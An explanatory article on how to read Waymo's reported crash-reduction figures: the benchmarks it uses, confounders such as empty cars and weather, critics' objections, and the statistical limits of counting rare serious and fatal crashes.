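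The second standard is fairer, but it depends on a model of how risk varies across the city. It matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo uses a benchmark of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.03 in Phoenix. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's rate there of 0.70 would still be about 81 per cent below the corrected benchmark.

Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty between trips. This could lower the injury rate without preventing any crashes, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But empty cars probably explain little of the difference, since crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less frequent.

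Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average driver, because that average includes distracted drivers and old cars, while Waymo's cars are new and have expensive sensors. According to Infobae, they think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating what happens if Waymo's cars replace a typical mix of today's driving, but too low a standard for judging whether the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Professional drivers might be a better benchmark for a taxi service, though Waymo says no public data covers their crashes and mileage in enough detail.

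The claim about emergency braking does not fit the pattern of crashes very well. Emergency braking mainly stops a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but among collisions between vehicles, Waymo's advantage was largest at junctions, where its cars had 13 injury crashes up to March 2026, compared with 340 expected from the benchmark. Its advantage was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 73 compared with 139 expected. These include crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind, because crashes are counted regardless of fault.

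Koopman objects that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and distract from unusual failures and traffic jams. Passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine counts as a crash only if the car hits something, so a fleet could do both repeatedly while its crash rate improved. The crash rates can still be correct, but a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis also needs other records.

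### What is still too rare to measure

In the figures to June 2026, the 95 per cent reduction in Waymo's crashes with serious injury or death amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three where the benchmark predicted 58. Waymo's advantage is clear, but three crashes are too few to establish its exact size. The expected number over that distance could plausibly be as high as about nine, which would still be about 85 per cent below the benchmark.

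Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the national one, and Waymo has 271 million. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

Crash rates from Phoenix and Los Angeles are also weak evidence of how the cars would perform in conditions they have rarely met, such as a northern winter. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on mapped city roads, and Waymo says the cities in its comparison get no significant snow.
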